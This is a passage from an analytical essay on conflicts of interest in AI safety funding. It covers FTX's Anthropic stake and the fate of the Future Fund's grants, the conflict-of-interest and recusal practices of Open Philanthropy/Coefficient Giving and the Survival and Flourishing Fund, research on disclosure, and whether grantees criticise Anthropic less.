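The evidence specific to Anthropic comes from the trial, where Peter Easton, an accounting expert testifying for the prosecution, traced $500 million of customer deposits to the company. *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024), a bankruptcy filing by a group of FTX customers, cites his testimony. The customers wanted the court to treat the Anthropic shares as theirs, so they stood to gain from this account. But they also quoted FTX's new managers, who had no such interest, as saying that FTX's ventures were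 "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds".

Easton also testified that customer money went to charitable foundations, according to the Mendoza School of Business. FTX's customers may therefore have unknowingly paid for safety grants as well as the Anthropic shares.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the jury should have heard how well his investments turned out. He cited the Anthropic stake, which he said would reach $1 billion to $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried’s bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The judges held that later gains were irrelevant because customers were defrauded as soon as he moved their money to Alameda. His petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in late October 2026, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026).

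### The Future Fund's grants

The Future Fund gave out $132 million in 262 grants in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. The AI safety grants equaled well over half of the average annual AI safety funding linked to effective altruism before 2021, based on estimates in *Gods and Demons*.

The fund gave out some of the money through an open call for applications. The other part of its main experiment was regranting, in which it gave outsiders a budget and let them choose the grantees. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 part-time regrantors, most with between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months. The fund reasoned that large donors often miss good opportunities that well-connected individuals would spot.

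FTX money went to several well-known safety groups. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022.

### Whether the Anthropic stake could have shaped the grants

Regranting made it harder for Bankman-Fried's financial interests to affect the choice of grantees. The regrantors didn't own FTX's Anthropic shares, and many small decisions by different people are difficult to steer. But the fund chose the regrantors and could decide whose budget to renew, so a regrantor who hoped for renewal had some reason to avoid embarrassing the donor.

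The fund also had few opportunities to protect Anthropic, because it would have received few proposals that threatened the company. It operated for only nine months, all before Claude's public release, when outsiders had no Anthropic product to test and little conduct to criticise.

A list of grants can't settle whether the stake biased the fund's decisions, because bias would show up mainly in the applications the fund rejected. A proper test would compare rejected and successful proposals of similar quality, and check whether those likely to cause trouble for Anthropic were rejected more often. It would also have to establish which regrantors knew and cared about the stake.

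### What happened to the grantees

On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later with $8 billion missing from customer accounts. The Future Fund's entire team resigned. They said they believed the fund could not honour its committed grants, and they questioned whether its money was legitimate.

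Longterm Wiki estimates that FTX left about $160 million in promised grants to effective altruist causes unpaid. This is probably too high, since the Future Fund's total commitments by September 2022 were only about that size, including grants it had already paid. A group that had hired researchers counting on a promised grant now had to find other money for their salaries.

Grantees that had already received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company's estate, which gathers its assets to pay creditors, recover certain payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, and all the Future Fund's grants fell within that period. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment only to the extent that it gave something of value in return. Anthropic had given FTX shares that the estate could sell, while safety groups had given it nothing that a creditor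 could use.

The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In October 2023, FTX's lawyers asked the bankruptcy court to let them demand records from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received. That December, Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, announced a settlement in which it agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

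Having to repay a grant can be worse than never receiving it. Suppose a group gets $1 million, spends $700,000 on salaries and then has to return all of it. It must find the $700,000 elsewhere, probably from other safety donors, whose gifts would in effect go to FTX's creditors. Getting the whole grant in advance protects a group if a donor runs out of money or changes its mind, but not if the donor's bankruptcy estate can reclaim it.

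### The sale of the shares

In February 2024, FTX's estate asked for permission to sell its Anthropic shares. By then, new funding rounds had reduced the stake to 7.84%, according to Unchained. The estate wanted to sell while AI companies were popular and before another round reduced its stake further. It also warned that the value of such shares could change quickly, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

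The customers who had cited Easton's testimony objected that the estate could not sell shares bought with their deposits. If the court allowed a sale, they wanted the proceeds held separately until it decided who owned them. They also complained that the estate planned to sell without disclosing the buyers or prices. The judge approved the sale plan that month.

The estate sold its Anthropic shares in two stages at about $30 a share, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. In the first sale, agreed in March, 24 buyers took 29.5 million shares, according to The Block. An Abu Dhabi investment company, ATIC Third International Investment, bought more than half of those shares for $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $50 million. The Ford Foundation, a large charitable foundation, also bought shares,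 Cryptonewz (2024) reported.

The first sale raised $884 million, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Haqshanas reported in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the estate later sold the remaining 15 million shares for more than $450 million. The sales to all buyers raised about $1.34 billion in total, which Grigera Naón mistakenly attributes to Jane Street alone.

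The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and equalled about a sixth of the $8 billion shortfall. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, writes that the stake "substantially helped" to fund their restitution. FTX promised customers 100% of what their holdings had been worth when it collapsed, which was much less than the holdings were later worth. Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024) gives the example of SOL, a cryptocurrency that traded at $16 on the day of the bankruptcy, about 9% of its price in April 2024. A customer with 100 SOL had a claim for $1,600, but buying the coins back that April would have cost nearly $18,000.

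Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety depends on the investor keeping the proceeds. Alameda's investment made a profit of more than $800 million, but that profit belonged to a bankrupt company that owed its customers far more.

### What the stake would have been worth in 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk calculates that FTX's former holding would have been worth $43.3 billion at that price, about 32 times what the estate received. At the offer price of $83, it would have been worth about $37 billion.

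| Date | Share of Anthropic | Value of the whole stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, second funding round | 13.56% | $500m (price paid) |
| January 2024 | 7.84% | About $1.4bn, at a reported valuation of $18.4bn |
| 2024, two sales | Sold | $1.34bn (received) |
| November 2026, offer price | About 2.5% (estimate) | About $37bn (estimate) |
| 19 November 2026, closing price | About 2.5% (estimate) | About $43bn (estimate) |

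These estimates assume that Anthropic split its shares ten-for-one before the listing. Without a split, the 44.5 million shares would have been worth only $4.3 billion at $97.17 each, and dilution would have had to cut the stake from 7.84% to about 0.25% in less than three years, which is implausible.

Some published figures are much higher because they ignore dilution. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* multiplied the estate's 7.84% stake from early 2024 by a $1.5 trillion valuation. By the listing, new share issues would have cut that percentage by about two-thirds.

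Bankman-Fried has criticised the bankruptcy administrators for selling the Anthropic shares, which later became worth far more than the estate received for them. But the administrators' job was to repay the customers whose money he had taken. Keeping the shares would have made those customers wait while the estate bet on a single young company, when they had already been harmed by the risks he took with their deposits.

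### Dependence on one donor

When FTX collapsed, the safety grantees lost their funding because they had relied on one man's fortune, which turned out to depend on fraud. The Anthropic shares didn't cause the losses and were among the estate's best assets. People sometimes treat the collapse as a warning against taking safety money from AI investors, but the grantees would have lost their funding even if Bankman-Fried had never invested in Anthropic.

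Regranting didn't reduce that risk. The 21 regrantors judged differently what to fund, but all their budgets came from the same source and disappeared together. A group with grants from three regrantors might have mistakenly thought it had three funders.

If Bankman-Fried had been honest and FTX had survived, his grantees would have had steady funding from a large Anthropic shareholder. It would then have mattered a great deal whether they held back criticism of the company, especially once Claude was on the market. FTX collapsed before anyone could find out, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether grantees criticize a company less when their donor holds non-voting shares in it.

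The two problems also need different remedies. Selling the Anthropic shares in early 2022 would have removed a conflict of interest but saved none of the grants. Cash reserves and several separate donors would have helped grantees survive the collapse, but grantees still wouldn't have been independent of Anthropic if those donors also held its shares.

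## 2017 to 2026: how grantmakers disclose ties and step aside from decisions

A grantmaker whose staff have ties to an AI company can disclose the ties or keep those staff out of decisions that the ties might bias. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, does both, but since 2017 it has mostly disclosed ties internally rather than publicly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads its decisions over several evaluators, so one of them can more easily step aside.

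### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing staff ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff in 2017. But that August, it stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees by default and removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as one reason for taking down most disclosures, since some seemed to intrude needlessly on staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy had also changed its mind about what information was important to share. It left a few disclosures online because people had already discussed them publicly or because readers needed them to follow the case for a grant.

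The privacy argument is strong when, for example, a grant investigator is dating a junior employee of a small charity, because a public notice would expose someone who never sought attention. It is weaker for a tie to a senior figure at a large organisation, and Open Philanthropy could have described many ties without naming anyone.

Open Philanthropy also argued that refusing every grant where staff knew the applicants would mean missing some of its best opportunities. That is a good reason to allow such grants, but not to keep the ties private. While the disclosures were online, an outsider could have counted how often groups with personal ties won grants and how large those grants were. Removing the disclosures made this much harder.

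### What Coefficient requires of its staff

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could cause a conflict. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial supporters who are connected to the investigator's grants. Investigators update their lists at least once a year and give them to Coefficient, which doesn't publish them.

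Coefficient's lawyers review each list, consult senior staff and sometimes the investigator, and recommend what to do. For a weak tie, the investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. For a stronger one, Coefficient may require an independent reviewer to assess the proposal. The strictest remedy is recusal, where the investigator withdraws from the case. The remedy depends on how strong the tie is, how likely it is to bias the decision or look unfair, and whether anyone else could do the work.

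In a small field, a grantmaker may let reviewers with strong ties to an applicant stay involved because no one else is qualified. Suppose only two people at a grantmaker can judge a proposal for testing AI models, and both used to work with the applicant. If both stepped aside, someone who doesn't understand the proposal would have to decide, so the lawyers might require only disclosure.

At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that the manager and other approvers know about the tie. Coefficient may treat a failure to disclose as a performance problem, and it promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone. It also bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary doesn't name those companies, and the ban doesn't require staff to sell shares they already own.

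The 2026 text differs from Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, the version online in 2025. In the older version, the lawyers listed "material conflicts" that required an investigator to take certain steps. In the 2026 version, the lawyers recommend steps, but both versions later call the steps "required", so the practice may not have changed. Coefficient also dropped a set of examples, including an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

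The main addition is advice against sitting on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees. Directors owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality, which can conflict with their work for Coefficient. Coefficient still allows board service under certain conditions, but it encourages staff to become board observers or give detailed feedback instead. This advice would have counted against Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and a grantee. It wouldn't apply to a seat at Anthropic, which isn't a nonprofit, though the same reasons hold there.

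The public summary applies to "team members" and does not cover what Coefficient's donors own. It defines a conflict as a clash between a person's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. An investigator with $5,000 of Anthropic shares would have to list them before working on a grant that could affect the company, but the summary does not require the same of a donor with a stake thousands of times larger. Coefficient dealt with some donor holdings separately in October 2026, when it adopted its default of sending equity from AI investments to a malaria charity.

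### Karnofsky's interest in Anthropic

After he left OpenAI's board in 2021, Karnofsky continued to help run Open Philanthropy while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic. The usual conflict rules mostly concern ties to the organisation that receives a grant. They fit this situation badly because his tie was to a company that grantees might test, criticise or try to regulate. Funding such a grantee could hurt Anthropic even if no money went to or from the company.

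Karnofsky's seniority made his conflict of interest even harder to manage. Staff lawyers can tell a junior investigator to drop a case, but it is awkward for them to say that to the person who runs the organisation. No public record shows which AI grants, if any, he stepped aside from.

When he began working on AI safety standards, he said he often started meetings by mentioning the tie if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He disclosed that his wife owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, but not how many. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He later edited one post to mention the OpenAI shares, which he said he should have included.

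If Anthropic's seven co-founders hold equal stakes, the unpledged part alone was worth about $4 billion at the November 2026 offer price.

In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end confusion about his role in funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being. Leaving the staff was a much clearer step than a private recusal, but he had already moved away from grantmaking by then.

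One reader replied that Karnofsky's conflict looked more alarming in his new job, because he would be trying to influence national policy and might be among the ten people with the most to lose from an AI pause. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no immediate plan to sell or give away all her shares, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He also thought selling would make little difference, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

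He was right that selling the shares would leave the marriage tie in place, but that is a reason to stay out of the subject altogether, which he had earlier said he might do. Instead, he kept working on it without power over grants and let people judge how much his conflict mattered.

Karnofsky said publicly that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares if it affected them at all. His main project makes the claim about the shares hard to judge. He was developing a framework in which AI developers look for early warning signs of dangerous abilities and commit to having protections ready in time, or to pausing until they do. A company could use such commitments to fend off stricter laws, but Karnofsky also wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly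 be stricter than whatever companies impose on themselves.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, reporting to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Anthropic did not announce the appointment but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman after he updated his LinkedIn profile. At Carnegie, he had written about the principles behind such policies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Within about a year he had gone from a leading safety funder to an outside scholar of these policies to an employee designing one, which at least made his tie to Anthropic clear.

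### Muehlhauser's two roles

Luke Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. While he sat on Anthropic's board, he had a duty to the company and also helped choose which groups got money to work on the rules that might govern it. He resigned in 2024. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and he said the board seat conflicted with its policy advocacy.

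Some observers thought he had given up the wrong role. In their view, Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar beliefs to run its policy grants, while a safety specialist on Anthropic's board was harder to replace. Others doubted there was much of a conflict, since Open Philanthropy seemed to fund mainly policy work that Anthropic already supported, such as research on evaluating models.

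That doubt leaves out part of the problem. If a company's director pays for research into AI laws and the company likes the results, rivals can reasonably suspect that the laws will favour the company. The director also knows the company's confidential plans and can't tell grantees about them, even when those plans would change what the grantees work on. Agreement between Anthropic and the groups he funded would therefore have made his two roles look worse.

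Muehlhauser's resignation was a remedy that outsiders could verify, unlike an internal recusal. It also cost the safety field a vote inside the company.

### Carlsmith's move and his Anthropic shares

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team researching how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

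Before he started, he negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there, but he may write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells Anthropic's communications staff what he plans to write. If the arrangement stopped him from writing as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

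Carlsmith's pay includes Anthropic shares. One reader argued that someone who helps assess whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, because for employees with shares, "deciding in favor of safety will cause them to lose money". He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question under review. His reasons included being able to donate, help his family and fund his own projects.

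Carlsmith raised the possibility that Anthropic could remove this conflict by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. He also warned against expecting them to refuse shares and get nothing in return. Shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies, so a researcher who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to take a job making models more powerful instead.

Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he didn't notice his shares affecting him when he argued for costly safety measures. A reader pointed out that people often don't notice what sways them. One participant thought shares might help in arguments inside the company, because colleagues would know that the person urging caution stood to lose money too. That advantage disappears outside the company, where many people assume warnings about AI are marketing.

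Coefficient's conflict list includes former employers, but the public summary does not mention future ones. An investigator who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to avoid annoying it, even months before taking a job there. US federal officials must step aside from matters that would affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, and a grantmaker could adopt the same rule. The rule would have mattered less for Carlsmith, who mostly did research, than for someone choosing which watchdogs to fund.

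### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides decisions

SFF uses the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn, SFF's main donor, chooses evaluators called recommenders. In a 2021 round, each recommender described each applicant with three settings: how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could usefully spend, and how quickly the benefit of extra money fell in between. Software then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant that recommender currently valued most, until the money ran out.

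This method favours applicants that one recommender loves over those that everyone mildly likes, so a group that annoys AI companies needs only one strong supporter. Suppose three recommenders each control $1 million and a watchdog asks for $300,000. If two would give it nothing but the third thinks it is the best applicant, the watchdog gets all $300,000. A majority vote would have given it nothing.

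After looking through the applications, the recommenders in the 2021 round declared their conflicts of interest and voted on how to handle them. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join other discussions about it or give it money. Recusal has less of a downside under this system than at Coefficient because the other recommenders can still fund the applicant.

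The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, among the six recommenders on the main track. That track gave MIRI $46,000, or 0.3% of its $15 million. The three recommenders on a separate track concerned with freedom gave MIRI $1.56 million, about 11% of their $14 million. One would expect these figures if Bourgon and Soares stepped aside from decisions about MIRI, though the other four main-track recommenders may also have been less keen on it. Recusal would not have stopped the two from rating groups that competed with MIRI for money.

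Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. Anonymity protects them from lobbying and from the anger of rejected applicants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they have ties to AI companies or to the groups they fund.

Tallinn still has a lot of power. He picks the recommenders and decides how much money to give on each one's advice. If he cut the third recommender's budget in the example above to $100,000, the watchdog would get at most $100,000 without his having to reject it. In 2025 he could also make final adjustments to the grants. SFF's published totals combine his inputs with the recommenders', so outsiders can't tell what he changed. Funders may also make grants that the process didn't endorse, according to SFF's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

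SFF could make his influence visible by publishing each grant before and after his adjustments. This would show whether he regularly cut grants to Anthropic's critics, but not whether he had avoided choosing recommenders who were likely to support those critics.

SFF does publish the source of its money. The 2025 grant list on its website names Tallinn as the funder of a $516,000 recommendation for Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed that year. OpenAI's lawyer had asked whether the backers of such groups owned equity in competitors, and Tallinn owned shares in Anthropic. This tie doesn't show that Encode was working for Anthropic, but readers have to learn about the shares elsewhere because the grant list doesn't mention them.

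SFF has also tried to make grantees less dependent on Tallinn. More than a quarter of the money in the 2025 round was in matching pledges, which a group can collect only by raising money from other donors. Matching pledges made up $1.39 million of MIRI's $1.6 million.

### Whether disclosure works

Almost every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. The idea is that people who know about a bias can correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins and found that disclosure could make things worse.

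Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results of the experiment, which had 147 students. Some students were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. The researchers paid all estimators for accuracy. They paid one group of advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid the rest more if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose adviser gained from overestimates saw a note in large bold type explaining that incentive, and others saw no note.

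| Average result | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advice less, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, too little to offset the increase. Their individual guesses were further off than when the conflict was hidden, although their average guess came close to the jars' true average of $18.16 because high and low guesses cancelled out. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, and the fall in earnings narrowly missed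 the usual threshold.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, and they may have expected the estimator to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers that were far too high or too low. Telling the students that the source was trying to push their answers in that direction made no significant difference.

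Students tended to undervalue the coin jars, so inflated advice could be closer to the truth. Cain and colleagues addressed this flaw in a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. This time estimators significantly discounted advice from advisers who disclosed a conflict, but disclosure affected advisers' and estimators' earnings in much the same way as in the first study.

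The experimenters wrote of the coin study, "We do not believe that this is a general result," in a passage that Decision Science News reproduced in *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three of them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. Disclosure reduced bias when estimators received feedback and advisers could build reputations, when estimators could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

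Cain and Banker argue that these successes depended on obvious lies. Advisers often knew the right answer within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was clearly lying. Most real advisers are unsure of the answer and may sincerely believe what suits them. Cain has an interest in defending the original result, but the objection applies well to AI safety. Nobody finds out afterward whether a grant to one group would have done more good than a grant to another, so a biased grantmaker can't be caught the way a lying adviser can.

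Karnofsky's readers had a similar task to the estimators'. They knew about his marriage but could not tell how far it had moved his views, or in which direction. But unlike the students, they could take their time, check his arguments and read people who disagreed with him. There is also no evidence that he exaggerated because he had disclosed the tie.

Coefficient's internal disclosures are more likely to work because the people who receive them can bring in another reviewer. But Cain and Banker describe studies in which people felt pressured to follow an adviser's suggestion after a disclosure, since rejecting it would look like an accusation. A manager who has just heard that a grant would go to a colleague's friend may hesitate to ask for a second opinion for the same reason. Coefficient's policy reduces that pressure by having lawyers recommend the remedy.

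Competition might reduce bias more than disclosure does. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make bias worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Funders of AI safety groups face little such competition. A group that suspects Coefficient of bias can apply elsewhere, but there are few other large funders, and one of them, SFF, depends mainly on Tallinn's money.

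## 2023 to 2026: do groups funded by Anthropic's backers criticise it less?

If donors' Anthropic shares made safety groups more cautious, the groups they fund should criticise the company less than other groups do, or later and more mildly. Jaan Tallinn's grantees don't fit this pattern, since they include several of Anthropic's harshest critics. The grantees of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, are harder to judge, because its staff have defended them with examples of criticism of AI companies in general rather than Anthropic specifically. For any group, criticism it decided not to make would also be missing from the public record.

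### The accusations

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the charge to a wide audience in October 2023. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for policy fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created. Horizon paid fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board.

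Critics thought this network could help Anthropic by drawing lawmakers' attention to future catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and copyright, where new rules would restrict AI companies immediately. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also worried about proposals to license advanced AI developers, because only a few companies could cope with licensing. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a stake.

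Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated its donors or grantees "misguided". He argued that licensing would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but spare smaller companies, whose less dangerous models would need no licence. That is true of companies below the licensing threshold, but a start-up that wanted to cross it would face the same paperwork as Anthropic with far less money, so licensing could still protect the leading companies from new competition.

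Anthropic's own position doesn't fit well with the theory that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting licences to benefit the company. Its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policies and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that the programme valued ideological diversity. The fellows' views probably did lean towards Open Philanthropy's, as one would expect from a funder with strong opinions, whether or not its donor owns shares.

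David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, made a different accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

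The following month, Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and others, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimated that a small circle of donors had spent more than $1 billion on efforts to address existential risks from AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which these donors do not emphasise.

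Sacks thinks safety groups criticise AI too much, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks Open Philanthropy stopped them from criticising it enough. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" for refusing to consider a pause in AI development. She says she now knows it was protecting Anthropic, but offers no document or inside account to support this.

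Her earlier argument was more modest. According to *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a forum post from the time, she argued that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing their influence. A funder with no shares could have the same fear, and Open Philanthropy had already paid for influence at OpenAI without owning any of it.

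Sacks accuses donors with Anthropic shares of funding rules that keep rivals out, and Elmore accuses them of refusing to fund a halt that would stop Anthropic too. If both are right, the donors' grantees would support the laws Anthropic wanted and keep quiet about the ones it resisted. The grantees did not do this over California's SB 1047, the most important AI bill of 2024.

### Muehlhauser's reply

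Late in 2024, the year he left Anthropic's board, Muehlhauser answered critics of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. He wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees regularly did so in official communications, but that "this happens too infrequently". He added that grantees also regularly proposed policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose.

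He warned against inferring Open Philanthropy's motives from its refusals to fund. It declined most of the opportunities it saw, often because another funder was better suited, and he said most outside guesses about its reasons were wrong. His warning is reasonable, but it also means outsiders can't tell a refusal on the merits from one that protects a donor's investment.

When readers asked for examples, Muehlhauser posted some that a colleague had collected of staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies, which he called a "convenience sample". They included remarks by individuals, a set of grades that several grantees had contributed to, and an open letter that several had signed.

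One reader questioned the inclusion of Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox's Future Perfect section, because Future Perfect had never listed Open Philanthropy as a funder. Muehlhauser conceded that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, and that including a second journalist from the section was also a mistake. The reader also asked about Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, because the reader remembered the centre avoiding Open Philanthropy's money for a while due to conflicts of interest. Neyman was a stronger example, since Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and was willing to do so again.

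The mistake matters because the list included an independent journalist's work as evidence that grantees speak freely. Piper wrote some of the most damaging reporting on OpenAI, and the same reader thought she and her colleagues valued their financial independence from Open Philanthropy.

Even without errors, a sample chosen to prove a point can show only that some grantees criticise AI companies. To show that grantees do so as often as other groups, Muehlhauser would have needed a list of everyone who could have spoken. He would also have needed to separate criticism of Anthropic from criticism of OpenAI, in which Moskovitz had no comparable investment.

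Muehlhauser's own beliefs are better evidence against Elmore's theory. He has written that he has personally believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose almost all power. He added that people who believe this should argue for it loudly. But he thinks most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Someone who thinks that might decline to fund a protest group even if he didn't care about Anthropic's share price.

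Cost was probably not the reason, since PauseAI US had a budget of about $440,000, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Either Open Philanthropy's staff thought the campaign would do little good or some harm, or they had a reason they didn't want to tell her.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that some groups might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies, and his team referred such groups to other donors. This helps only if those donors agree to fund them. The reader who had found the errors estimated that most grants Good Ventures didn't want ended up without funding, though Muehlhauser disputed the reader's account of how much Open Philanthropy depended on Good Ventures.

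The same reader accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it, but guessed this was much less true of Good Ventures. He thought a group could lose a grant by publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz. If so, a grantee might hesitate to write about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares even if it felt free to criticise the company's safety policy.

### Secret non-disparagement terms, 2024

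OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements that stopped former employees from criticising them, and these agreements became public in 2024. That makes it possible to compare how critics treated the two companies over similar conduct.

In May 2024, Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise it and losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised the next day, and within a week OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise.

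About six weeks after her story, Oliver Habryka wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had also used such agreements and had forbidden people to reveal them. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates LessWrong and has received grants from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. He said the company regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them.

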